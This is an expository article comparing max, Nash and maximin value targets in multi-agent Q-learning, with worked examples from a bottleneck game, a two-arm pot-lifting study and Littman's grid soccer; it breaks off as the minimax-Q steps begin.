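# Max, Nash and maximin value targets in multi-agent Q-learning

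## Markov games, Q-learning and the three value targets

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each action in each situation, and after every step it moves one of these numbers slightly toward a better estimate. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989 for an agent that is alone in its environment. When other agents share the environment, the value of a situation depends on what they will do, which the agent usually cannot know in advance, so it has to make an assumption. Three assumptions have shaped much of the research: that the others will act in the agent's favour (max); that everyone will play an equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its strategy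 alone (Nash); or that the others will act to harm the agent as much as possible (maximin).

### Q-learning for a single agent

The standard model of a lone agent is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted reward, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. (One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process goes on after each step.) Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. Q-learning then makes the change

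$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the value target, the number the Q-value moves toward, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. Suppose the old Q-value is 5, the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best Q-value in the next state is 10. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the Q-value to 5.5.

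Taking the maximum is correct here because the agent itself will choose the next action and can pick the best one. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the learning rate slowly enough. Choosing the highest-valued action in each state then gives an optimal policy. This policy is deterministic (it never randomizes) and stationary (its choice depends only on the current state).

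### Markov games

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model for several agents in 1953 and called it a stochastic game. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought it to AI under its other name, Markov game, as he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. The states stay as before, but each of $n$ agents has its own set of actions. In each state, all agents choose at the same time, and their joint action, one action from each, determines every agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent maximises its own discounted reward. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and a Markov game with one state is a matrix game, which game theorists write as a table of payoffs.

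Markov games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, and their only problem is coordination. A general-sum game can have any rewards, so the agents' interests may agree in one state and conflict in another.

With more than one agent, there may be no policy that is optimal regardless of what the others do. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The first player's best choice is whichever side the second chooses, and no single choice, even a randomised one, is best against both. An agent still has a best response,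 which is a policy that earns the most against the policies the others are actually playing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest.

### From a Q-table to a stage game

The simplest way to use Q-learning in a Markov game is to leave the algorithm unchanged. The agent keeps a table over its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This gives the own-action max target, which is the ordinary Q-learning target. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find two faults in it. An action's value depends on what the other agents do at the same moment, which a table over the agent's own actions cannot record. The largest entry for the next state is therefore no longer a sensible estimate of that state's value.

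The first fault has an easy cure: keep a Q-value for every joint action. If $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action and $r_i$ the reward of agent $i$, the update becomes

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\, V_i(s')\,\big].$$

All the difficulty now sits in one slot, $V_i(s')$, the worth to agent $i$ of arriving in the next state.

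The Q-values of all the joint actions at a given state form the payoff table of a one-shot game, called the stage game, in which the agents act once, receive the Q-values of their joint action, and stop. Because these payoffs already include discounted future rewards, Littman could treat a Markov game as a collection of separate matrix games, one for each state. Filling the slot therefore means deciding what the stage game is worth to agent $i$.

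### Four ways to fill the slot

A small example helps to keep the answers apart. Two agents meet at a bottleneck, and each can yield or push. The first number in each cell is the agent's Q-value, the second is the other's. (Game theorists know games of this shape as chicken.)

| | Other yields | Other pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent pushes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

**Own-action max.** The agent has only a table over its own actions, and uses

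$$V_i(s') = \max_{a_i} Q_i(s',a_i).$$

The entries are averages over the actions the other agent took. If the partner yields three times in four, yielding averages 2.5 and pushing averages 3, so the value is 3. If the partner yields half the time, both actions average 2. The value therefore reflects past experience and becomes outdated when the partner changes.

**Joint max.** The agent has the joint-action table and takes its largest entry:

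$$V_i(s') = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}).$$

This target takes the maximum over the other agents' actions as well as the agent's own, as if the others would help produce the agent's favourite outcome. In the example, its value is 4, the payoff from pushing while the other agent gives way. Littman (2001) named this target Friend-Q in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*. The word "max" alone can refer to either of the first two targets, which behave quite differently.

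**Nash.** The agent works out a Nash equilibrium $(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$ of the stage game, where $\sigma_j$ gives the probabilities with which agent $j$ picks its actions, and uses its own expected payoff there:

$$V_i(s') = \mathrm{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s'),\dots,Q_n(s')\big) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \sigma_1(a_1)\cdots\sigma_n(a_n)\,Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}).$$

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman built the Nash-Q algorithm on the Nash value target. The bottleneck has three equilibria. In the first, the agent pushes and the other yields, which is worth 4 to the agent. In the second, the roles are reversed, and the agent gets 1. In the third, each agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push or yield, and the agent gets 2 on average. The formula does not determine which equilibrium to use. Game theorists call the problem of getting all agents to settle on the same equilibrium "equilibrium selection".

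**Maximin.** Here the agent picks the mixture of actions whose worst case is best. With $\pi$ for the agent's action probabilities and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the others,

$$V_i(s') = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{a_{-i}} \sum_{a_i} \pi(a_i)\, Q_i(s',a_i,a_{-i}).$$

At the bottleneck the maximin value is 1, which the agent guarantees by always yielding, since any chance of pushing lowers its payoff against an agent that pushes. Littman's 1994 algorithm, minimax-Q, uses this target, and it appears as Foe-Q in the later Friend-or-Foe paper. The maximin value is the agent's security level in the stage game, the expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

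In general the best mixture is not obvious by inspection, and the agent finds it with a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a_i}\pi(a_i)\,Q_i(s',a_i,a_{-i}) \ge v \ \text{ for every } a_{-i}, \qquad \sum_{a_i}\pi(a_i)=1,\quad \pi(a_i)\ge 0.$$

Each constraint covers one action the others might take, and $v$ is the payoff guaranteed against all of them. Littman illustrates the method with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores $-1$. The constraint against rock is $\pi(\text{paper}) - \pi(\text{scissors}) \ge v$, against paper $\pi(\text{scissors}) - \pi(\text{rock}) \ge v$, and against scissors $\pi(\text{rock}) - \pi(\text{paper}) \ge v$. The three left-hand sides sum to 0, so $v$ cannot exceed 0, and playing each action a third of the time achieves 0. A deterministic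 choice guarantees only $-1$. If the players took turns instead of moving simultaneously, randomising would be unnecessary and the formula would reduce to $\max_{a_i}\min_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s',a_i,a_{-i})$.

Besides these four, Shoham and colleagues describe learners that estimate how often the others have taken each action and take the best expected payoff given those frequencies. These learners again assume that the others will behave as they have in the past, but they keep the joint-action table, so they can revise their forecast of the others without relearning the value of each joint action.

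### What the agent has to see and compute

All four targets require the agent to see the state. Beyond that their demands differ.

| Target | Agent must observe | Tables it keeps | Work at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-action max | Own actions and rewards | One, over its own actions | Find the largest entry |
| Joint max | Own rewards, everyone's actions | One, over joint actions | Find the largest entry |
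| Maximin | Own rewards, everyone's actions | One, over joint actions | Solve a linear program |
| Nash | Everyone's rewards and actions | One per agent, over joint actions | Find an equilibrium |

The Nash target needs the most storage and computation. An equilibrium depends on every agent's rewards, so each agent must observe the others' rewards and maintain their Q-tables as well as its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the storage grows exponentially with the number of players. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions per state, so joint max and maximin need 625 numbers per state, Nash needs 2,500, and own-action max needs five. Finding the equilibrium is also hard, because the problem is PPAD-complete and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class. Littman was concerned even about the linear program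 for maximin, since the learner has to solve it inside the innermost loop.

In practice, observing other agents' rewards is often harder than observing their actions. A robot can see where another robot moves, but not the reward that the other robot's designer assigned to that move, and an opponent has good reason to conceal its rewards.

### The order of the three values

In any stage game, for any Nash equilibrium,

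$$\text{maximin} \;\le\; \text{Nash} \;\le\; \text{joint max}.$$

An agent's Nash value lies between its maximin and max values. Its maximin strategy earns at least the maximin value against any strategies the other agents play, including their equilibrium strategies. The agent's own equilibrium strategy is a best response to those equilibrium strategies, so it earns at least as much as the maximin strategy would. The Nash payoff is also an average of entries in $Q_i$, so it cannot exceed the largest entry. At the bottleneck, the maximin value is 1 and the max value is 4. The three equilibria there have values 1, 2 and 4, so a Nash value can equal either bound.

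If Nash Q-learning converges, the ordering of the three values in a single stage game also holds for the complete Q-tables. Applying the joint-max update to the converged Nash table cannot lower any entry, because the joint-max value of the next state is at least as large as the Nash value it replaces. Repeating the update converges to the joint-max table, so every joint-max entry is at least as large as the corresponding Nash entry. Similarly, repeating the maximin update from the Nash table never raises an entry and converges to the maximin table, so no maximin entry exceeds the corresponding Nash entry.

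Two of the values in the ordering coincide in each of two classes of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the other agent's best response is the one that minimizes this agent's payoff. An equilibrium strategy therefore already faces its worst case, so its payoff is guaranteed and the Nash value cannot exceed the maximin value. By the ordering, the Nash value cannot be lower either, so the two are equal and every equilibrium has the same payoff. In a common-payoff game, the joint action with the largest payoff is best for every agent, and none can gain by deviating from it, so the joint max is the payoff of the best Nash equilibrium. A third target adds a distinct value only in games that belong to neither class.

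Outside zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy may guarantee less than the maximin strategy does, and this can happen even when the two values are equal. Take this stage game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Down** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents choose by a fair coin, and the row agent's expected payoff is 3. If the other agent always plays right instead, the row agent's expected payoff from tossing the coin falls to 2. The row agent's maximin strategy is to play up with probability 3/4, which gives an expected payoff of exactly 3 whatever the other agent plays. This matches the equilibrium payoff without the risk of a loss if the other agent deviates, but the expected payoff also never rises above 3, however badly the other agent plays.

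### What holds against unknown policies

An agent that follows a maximin policy taken from a correctly learned table can expect a discounted reward of at least its security level from any starting state. This holds whether the other agents are stationary, learning, colluding or fully informed of its policy, provided they don't know the outcomes of its random choices. The guarantee applies to the finished policy, not to play during learning. The table becomes correct only if the other agent keeps trying all of its actions, a condition that Bowling and Veloso make explicit. The other agent need not play well or converge. But if it never used its most damaging action during training, the entries for that action would keep their starting values, and the computed guarantee could be false.

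The maximin agent is safe but can miss larger wins against a weak opponent, because it keeps playing as though it faced a strong one. Littman describes the criterion as favouring conservative strategies that can force a draw over daring ones that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others. Minimax-Q is also not "rational" in Bowling and Veloso's sense, which Rawat adopts, because it does not converge to a best response when the other agents settle into fixed policies.

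An agent can count on its Nash value only if the others play the same equilibrium. If each agent at the bottleneck selects the equilibrium it likes best, both push and both get 0, which is below the security level of 1, even though neither has miscalculated. Shoham and colleagues object that, unlike the maximin strategy, a Nash strategy "has no prescriptive force". Learning could stop at an equilibrium, but the equilibrium gives a single agent no reason to play its part before it knows that the others will play theirs. Agreeing on a selection rule would solve this problem, but agents that can agree on one no longer face unknown policies.

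The joint-max target does not guarantee an agent any particular payoff. Two joint-max learners at the bottleneck each go for 4 and collide. The target works better among teammates, who all have their largest payoff in the same entry, but they can still fail to coordinate when there is a tie. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gives an example in which two agents each choose between two actions and receive 2 each if their choices match. Both matching joint actions attain the maximum, so agents that break the tie differently do not receive the payoff.

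Own-action max converges to a best response if the other agents are stationary, which none of the other three targets does in general. If the other agents are not stationary, it has no guarantee. It also produces deterministic policies, and in rock-paper-scissors a deterministic policy loses every round to an opponent that has learned it. Littman's Q-learners likewise lost every game of grid soccer to opponents trained to beat them.

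### Why max and maximin updates converge

Let $d$ be the largest absolute difference between matching entries of two Q-tables for the same game. Their joint max values for any state differ by at most $d$, because if no entry rises by more than $d$, neither does the largest entry. Their maximin values also differ by at most $d$. For any fixed mixture of the agent's actions and any fixed reply, the average payoff changes by at most $d$. The worst case of each mixture therefore changes by at most $d$, and so does the best of those worst cases.

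The update then multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$ and adds a reward that is the same for both tables, so after a full round of updates the largest difference is at most $\gamma d$. A map that shrinks all distances like this is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, attribute the success of Shapley's 1953 procedure for solving zero-sum games to this property of the maximin value, which the ordinary maximum shares.

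A learner sees single sampled transitions instead of full averages. The sampling noise averages out if the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The main benefit of the larger table is that the other agents' learning doesn't disrupt convergence, because the reward and next-state probabilities for a given *joint* action stay the same whatever policies produced it. The same arithmetic applies to own-action max, but it may still fail to converge because its entries average over the other agents' behaviour, which keeps changing.

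The Nash payoff lacks this property, as Bowling's counterexample shows. In the version below, his small quantity $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.1, and each cell gives the row agent's Q-value, then the column agent's.

| Joint action | First pair of Q-tables | Second pair of Q-tables |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Top, right | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Bottom, left | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Bottom, right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

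No entry differs by more than 0.1 between the two pairs of tables. In the first pair, bottom is better than top whatever the column agent does, and right is better than left whatever the row agent does, so the only equilibrium is bottom-right, which gives each agent 0.9. In the second pair, both preferences are reversed, so the only equilibrium is top-left, which gives each agent 1.1. The Nash values therefore differ by 0.2. Discounting by 0.9 reduces this only to 0.18, so the tables end up farther apart than they started. The joint-max value is 1.1 and the maximin value is 0.9 for both pairs, so the Nash value changes from the maximin value to the joint-max value.

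Each game has only one equilibrium, so equilibrium selection does not cause the jump here. When a game has several equilibria, the jump can be as large as the payoffs allow. Suppose two agents get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a cooperator facing a defector gets 0. If defecting against a cooperator gives 10.1, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a value of 1 to each agent. If it gives 9.9 instead, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and a rule that picks the better equilibrium returns 10.

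Bowling's example is a counterexample to a lemma in Hu and Wellman's original convergence proof for Nash-Q, and the repaired theorem needs restrictive conditions on every stage game encountered during learning. Ozdaglar and colleagues say that Shapley's procedure has no counterpart for general-sum games, because such a game has no unique value to use in the update. Some recent work restores the contraction by changing the game. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) gives each of two players its own adversary, making four players in all, and proves that with the other player's policy held fixed, the minimax update between a player and its adversary shrinks differences by the factor $\gamma$. This contraction relies on the zero-sum structure between player and adversary, as Shapley's relied on the zero-sum structure of his games.

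### Two senses of optimism

Researchers often call joint max the optimistic target, but this can be confused with an older use of "optimistic" in single-agent learning. An optimistic single agent gives actions it has hardly tried a high starting value, or adds a bonus that shrinks with each visit. It then tries those actions, and their values fall if the returns are lower than estimated. This kind of optimism comes from not knowing the environment, so it fades as the agent gains experience.

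Optimism about other agents does not fade with experience in the same way. After a million encounters at the bottleneck, the agent may know all four payoffs exactly, but the joint-max target will still be 4, even if the other agent has not yielded to a push in the last half-million. That entry is the correct payoff for pushing if the other agent yields, but the joint-max target wrongly treats the other agent's choice as though it were the agent's own.

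One algorithm can therefore combine optimism of the first kind with pessimism about other agents. Littman's minimax-Q already did so in 1994. It starts every Q-value at 1, the reward for a goal in his soccer game, so each untried joint action looks as good as scoring, but it computes its targets by assuming the worst the opponent could do in the next state. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) balance optimistic, cautious and best-response biases in a single learner for repeated games.

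## Two robot arms lifting a pot: three targets, three behaviours

At the bottleneck in the previous section, the max, Nash and maximin targets valued the same encounter differently. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Deep Networks for Diverse Q-Vectors*, Luo, Chen and Welsh (2024) used two simulated robot arms that have to lift a pot to study how the three targets affect behaviour. When both arms receive the same penalty for lifting, max should leave both arms still, Nash should have one arm do all the lifting, and maximin should have both lift together. The payoffs explain why maximin produces the most teamwork even though it makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other arm.

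### The task and its rewards

The arms and the pot come from robosuite, a software package for simulating robots. The pot has two handles and stands on a table between the arms. In the standard version of the task, both arms share a single score of at most 3. Each arm can contribute 0.5 by reaching its handle and 0.25 by gripping it, and the pot's height adds up to 1.5, as long as the pot tilts by no more than 30 degrees. The score does not depend directly on the arms' actions, so there is no penalty for effort. The task is a common-payoff game, in which neither arm gains by leaving the work to the other.

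Luo, Chen and Welsh gave each arm an individual reward on top of a shared one. Both arms still gain when the pot rises, but an arm that lifts may also receive a penalty that the other does not share. In one setting, each arm loses 5 in reward for lifting. In the other, only the second arm does. The arms' Q-values for the same joint action can then differ, and the researchers call the pair a Q-vector.

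### The algorithm

A robot arm's position varies continuously, so no table can hold a Q-value for every state. The study therefore uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the state. Such a network typically learns from a stored sample of past steps. A second copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, supplies the values for the targets so the targets don't shift with every update.

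At each next state, the algorithm applies one of three rules to the estimated Q-vectors and gets an action for each arm. Under max, an arm takes its own part in the joint action with its highest Q-value. Under Nash, the arms take their parts in an equilibrium that involves no randomising. Under maximin, an arm takes the action whose worst outcome is best. Putting the two actions together gives a joint action $(a_1^*, a_2^*)$, and the target for arm $i$ is

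$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a_1^*, a_2^*).$$

### When both arms pay to lift

We can work out what each rule should do from a two-by-two game. Let $p_1$ be the shared reward if one arm lifts and $p_2$ the shared reward if both do. With $p_1 = 10$, $p_2 = 12$ and a lifting cost of 5, the payoffs are as follows, with arm 1's first in each cell.

| | Arm 2 stays | Arm 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 |
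| **Arm 1 lifts** | 5, 10 | 7, 7 |

Under max, each arm chooses the action that could give it its largest payoff, which is 10 for staying still while the other arm lifts. Both arms therefore stay still, the pot remains on the table and each arm gets 0.

Under Nash, exactly one arm lifts. The lifting arm gets 5 and would get 0 if it stopped. The idle arm gets 10 and would get only 7 if it helped. Lifting together is not an equilibrium, because either arm gains 3 by letting go. Staying still together is not one either, because either arm gains 5 by lifting. Which arm lifts depends on equilibrium selection, and if each arm picked the equilibrium that gave it more, both would again stay still.

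Under maximin, each arm chooses the action with the best worst case. Staying can bring 0, while lifting brings at least 5, so both arms lift and each gets 7.

This is the bottleneck game in another form, with lifting in place of yielding and staying still in place of pushing. It also shows that teamwork can be less efficient. When both arms lift, they receive equal payoffs, but the total is 14, compared with 15 when only one lifts. The total falls because the second arm adds 2 to each arm's reward by helping but loses 5 from its own payoff.

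### Why caution produces teamwork

A maximin arm calculates its reward on the assumption that the other arm won't lift. Lifting alone earns $10 - 5 = 5$ and doing nothing earns 0, so it lifts. The other arm makes the same calculation, so both lift, contrary to that assumption, and each earns 7 instead of the calculated 5.

The three rules produce different behaviours only if lifting alone earns more than the 5 deducted for lifting ($p_1 > 5$) and the second arm's help adds less than that deduction ($p_2 - p_1 < 5$). If $p_2$ were 16, each arm would get 11 from lifting together, more than the 10 from standing by, and all three rules would have both arms lift. The second condition is plausible for this pot. *CLAS* (2022), a study of several arms manipulating one object, found that under robosuite's standard reward a single arm can earn the maximum at each step by tilting the pot and lifting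 it slightly off the table.

Now suppose that the pot is too heavy for one arm, so that $p_1 = 0$ and $p_2$ is still 12. The payoffs become:

| | Arm 2 stays | Arm 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 0, −5 |
| **Arm 1 lifts** | −5, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here staying still is the safe action, so maximin leaves both arms idle, while max has both lift. These predictions are the reverse of those for the light pot. Lifting together and staying idle together are both Nash equilibria. Maximin selects the action with the better worst case, which for the light pot happens to be the helpful one, so that example doesn't show that caution generally helps agents cooperate.

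Inaction can be an equilibrium even when robots have identical interests. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) gives the example of two robots that share one cost, the effort of moving plus a penalty for being close together. The cost is 1.0 if both stay where they are and 0.886 if they move apart in opposite directions. If only one robot moves, the added effort exceeds the reduction in the penalty, so standing still is a Nash equilibrium. Moving apart is also an equilibrium because it gives the lowest possible shared cost, so a Nash rule could return either.

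### When one arm lifts for free

In the study's other setting, only arm 2 pays to lift. With the light pot's $p_1 = 10$ and $p_2 = 12$, the game is:

| | Arm 2 stays | Arm 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 |
| **Arm 1 lifts** | 10, 10 | 12, 7 |

With the max target, the arms no longer leave the pot on the table. Arm 1's largest payoff is 12, for lifting together, so it lifts. Arm 2's largest is 10, for staying still while arm 1 lifts, so it stays still. Each arm gets 10. Arm 1 wrongly assumed that arm 2 would lift too, but this doesn't lower its payoff, because lifting is its better action whatever arm 2 does.

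The Nash target gives the same result. Arm 1 does better by lifting whatever arm 2 does, and arm 2 then gets 10 if it stays or 7 if it helps, so the game has one equilibrium and no selection problem.

Under maximin, both arms still lift, for payoffs of 12 and 7. Arm 2 gives up 3 to protect itself against arm 1 standing still. But arm 1 would lose at least 2 by standing still, and 10 if arm 2 also stood still. The maximin rule uses only an arm's own payoffs, so it cannot account for the other arm lowering its own payoff. This protection is therefore more useful when the other arm's rewards are unknown.

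The equal-cost setting is the better test of the study's algorithm because it separates all three rules. With unequal costs, a run in which arm 1 lifts alone fits both max and Nash.

### What the targets measure

Luo, Chen and Welsh use the names max, Nash and maximin for targets that differ from those of Littman's Friend-Q and minimax-Q. Friend-Q backs up the highest Q-value over all joint actions, and minimax-Q backs up the security level. The pot study works out which joint action the arms would take under a given rule, then backs up the Q-value of that action. In the equal-cost game, the resulting values are quite different from those of Littman's algorithms.

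| Rule | Combined action | Its value to each arm | Value in the older target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Both stay | 0 | 10 (joint maximum) |
| Nash | One lifts | 5 to the lifter, 10 to the other | The same |
| Maximin | Both lift | 7 | 5 (security level) |

Only the Nash row agrees, because an equilibrium payoff is already the value of a combined action. The values for the other two rules are out of their usual order. The study's max target is 0, the lowest of the three, and its maximin target is higher than the Nash payoff of the arm that lifts.

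The difference can change what an arm does earlier. Suppose arm 1 can either enter the equal-cost lifting game or take a certain payoff of 6 elsewhere, and ignore discounting. A Friend-Q learner values the game at 10 and enters, and if arm 2 is also a Friend-Q learner, both stay still and get 0. With the study's max target, arm 1 values the game at 0 and takes the 6. A Minimax-Q learner values the game at 5 and also takes the 6, while a learner using the study's maximin target values it at 7 and enters. Entering is then the right choice if arm 2 also lifts, but if arm 2 stays still, arm 1 gets 5, less than the certain 6.

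The study's target therefore predicts what an arm will earn if its partner follows the same rule. For two arms that learn together, this prediction is more accurate than the joint maximum or the security level. But it doesn't give a maximin learner the guarantee that minimax-Q offers against unknown partners, because the safety of an early action depends on later values calculated for a cooperative partner.

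The convergence argument for joint max and maximin doesn't apply here either, because the study's backed-up value can change by more than the Q-values do. Suppose lifting together were worth 9.9 to each arm in the equal-cost game, with everything else as before. Standing by while the other lifts is still worth 10, so under max both arms stay still and the backed-up value is 0. If lifting together were worth 10.1 instead, both arms would lift and the backed-up value would be 10.1. Raising one pair of entries by 0.2 therefore raises the target by 10.1, whereas the joint maximum rises only from 10 to 10.1. The maximin version jumps similarly at the point where lifting alone stops being worthwhile.

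### The runs that departed from prediction

Luo, Chen and Welsh ran each experiment six times, and some runs departed from the predictions. To explain these departures, they added a further term, $\delta$, to the rewards. The larger the gap between the payoffs an arm compares, the larger this term must be to change the arm's behaviour. In the equal-cost example, a max arm stays still because 10 is more than 7, so a shift of more than 3 reverses the choice. A maximin arm lifts because 5 is more than 0, so reversing its choice takes a shift of more than 5.

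The narrowest gap is arm 1's under max when lifting carries no penalty for it, with lifting together worth 12 and standing by worth 10. If lifting together were worth less than 10, lifting alone and letting arm 2 lift alone would tie as arm 1's best outcomes. If arm 1 broke the tie by standing by, neither arm would move.

A difference in rewards is a reasonable explanation, but errors in the network's estimates can reverse a choice in the same way. Since $\delta$ was introduced to explain runs that had already happened, it would take new runs to tell the two explanations apart. Six runs are also a small sample, since a rule that produced the predicted behaviour only 61% of the time would still produce it in all six about once in twenty experiments.

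Ding, Koh and colleagues had already found a Nash target to be sensitive to how rewards were split. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Robot Object Manipulation* (2020), they trained two simulated arms to move an object to a target position and angle. With a Nash target, the arms did better when one was responsible for position and the other for angle than when each was responsible for its own position and a share of the angle. Ordinary Q-learning with individual rewards was less affected by the split and reached a success rate of 80% within 8,000 episodes.

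### Other partners, mixed strategies and larger teams

The study's two arms learn together under the same rule, so the experiments do not test how an arm would fare with an unfamiliar partner. Under the equal-cost table, a max arm paired with a maximin arm should stay still and get 10, while its partner lifts and gets 5. If a share $q$ of an arm's partners lift, staying still earns $10q$ on average and lifting earns $5 + 2q$. The max arm therefore earns more when over five in eight partners lift. Below that share, the maximin arm earns more, and its average is never less than 5.

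Five eighths is also the probability of lifting in the game's third equilibrium, in which both arms randomise. Each arm's expected payoff is then 6.25, and the pot stays on the table in about one attempt in seven. The study leaves out such mixed strategies, although a deep Q-network can handle them. The Nash-DQN algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves for an equilibrium at each state and draws the agents' actions from its probabilities.

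With more than two agents, finding the equilibrium becomes the bottleneck. *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) trained two, three and four agents to bid against one another in repeated auctions. With four agents and bids from 0 to 15, a full payoff table has 65,536 joint actions, and solving the exact game became impractical. An alternative method in the paper needs less computation because it splits the game into pairs of agents and treats each pair as zero-sum. That may suit rival bidders, but it would misdescribe two arms that both gain when the pot rises.

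The exact version has a different problem with games like pot lifting. When it finds several equilibria in which no agent randomises, it averages them. In the equal-cost game, each arm would then lift half the time. This is not an equilibrium, because an arm whose partner lifts half the time earns 6 on average by lifting and 5 by staying. If both arms follow the average, neither lifts in a quarter of attempts.

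Robot arms can also compute an equilibrium from a model of their movements instead of learning one. *Coordinated Motion Planning for Multi-Arm Systems via Iterative LQ Games* (2026) does this for arms that observe the full state but not one another's control policies. Such arms generally cannot compute an exact equilibrium, so the method repeatedly solves a simpler game that approximates the real one near the current trajectory. Each arm's part in the solution is still a best response only if the other arms play their parts.

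### Later work on two-arm lifting

Later studies of two-arm lifting have mostly gone back to a single reward for the team. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break robosuite's lifting task into stages and write a reward function for each. The arms observe only part of each other's state and none of each other's actions. At one stage, the arms failed to lift the pot 5 cm. A second model analysed the learning curves and flagged the reward for keeping the pot level as too strong compared with the reward for lifting. Raising the lifting weight from 80 to 200, halving the balance weight and changing how the reward counted height solved the problem. The 2024 study had instead kept the reward and changed the target.

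*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (Luo, Chen and Liu, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 study, also drops the individual costs. It trains two arms on a shared reward for the height and tilt of an industrial component. Neither arm has access to the other's actions, so each uses an extra network to estimate them from the other arm's joint angles. Eight of ten training runs succeeded within 9,000 episodes, the same number as for a central controller with full information. On two physical arms, both methods lifted the component in about 24 seconds without squeezing or tearing it.

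The estimating network learns to output whichever action would raise the arm's own Q-value most, without comparing its output with what the other arm did. This is the joint-max assumption applied to continuous movements. It is reasonable with a shared reward, because what is best for one arm is best for both. If each arm received a penalty of 5 for lifting, the same method would tend to make each arm predict that the other will lift, and stay still itself. Luo, Chen and Liu leave tasks with partly conflicting interests to future work.

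## Grid soccer: learning for the worst case

Unlike two arms lifting a pot, which both gain when it rises, the agents in a two-player zero-sum game have no common interest. The maximin value also equals the Nash value in these games, so this is where the maximin target should do best. In 1994, Littman tested it on a small game modelled on soccer and compared it with the own-action max target of ordinary Q-learning.

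### The rules

Two players, A and B, occupy different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The game then carries out the two moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, it stays where it is and the other player ends up with the ball. A player scores one point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. The players then return to their starting squares, and the ball goes to one of them at random. The discount factor is 0.9, so an early goal is worth more than a late one.

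The two players can stand in 20 × 19 arrangements, and either can have the ball, which makes 760 states. With 25 joint actions in each state, minimax-Q needs 19,000 Q-values. Ordinary Q-learning, which records only the agent's own action, needs 3,800.

### Why a fixed attack fails

The best defence in this game is to stand where the attacker wants to go. If the attacker always makes the same move in a given position, a defender that has learned the move can block it indefinitely. Littman shows a position in which the attacker must choose at random between standing still and moving south to guarantee an opening.

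A simplified standoff gives an idea of what randomising is worth. Suppose the attacker goes left or right and the defender guards one side. If the defender guesses wrong, the attacker gets through, which is worth 1. If it guesses right, the two face the same standoff one turn later, worth $0.9v$, where $v$ is the value of the standoff. (In the real game the attacker might also lose the ball.) A defender that knows a fixed choice always guesses right, so $v = 0.9v$, which means $v = 0$. An attacker that tosses a fair coin gets through half the time whatever the defender does, so

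$$v = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9v, \qquad v \approx 0.91.$$

### Minimax-Q step by step

The algorithm stores a Q-value for every joint action in every state, plus a value $V(s)$ and action probabilities $\pi(s)$ for each state. The Q-values, state values and learning rate $\alpha$ all start at 1, and the action probabilities start equal. Each step then runs as follows.

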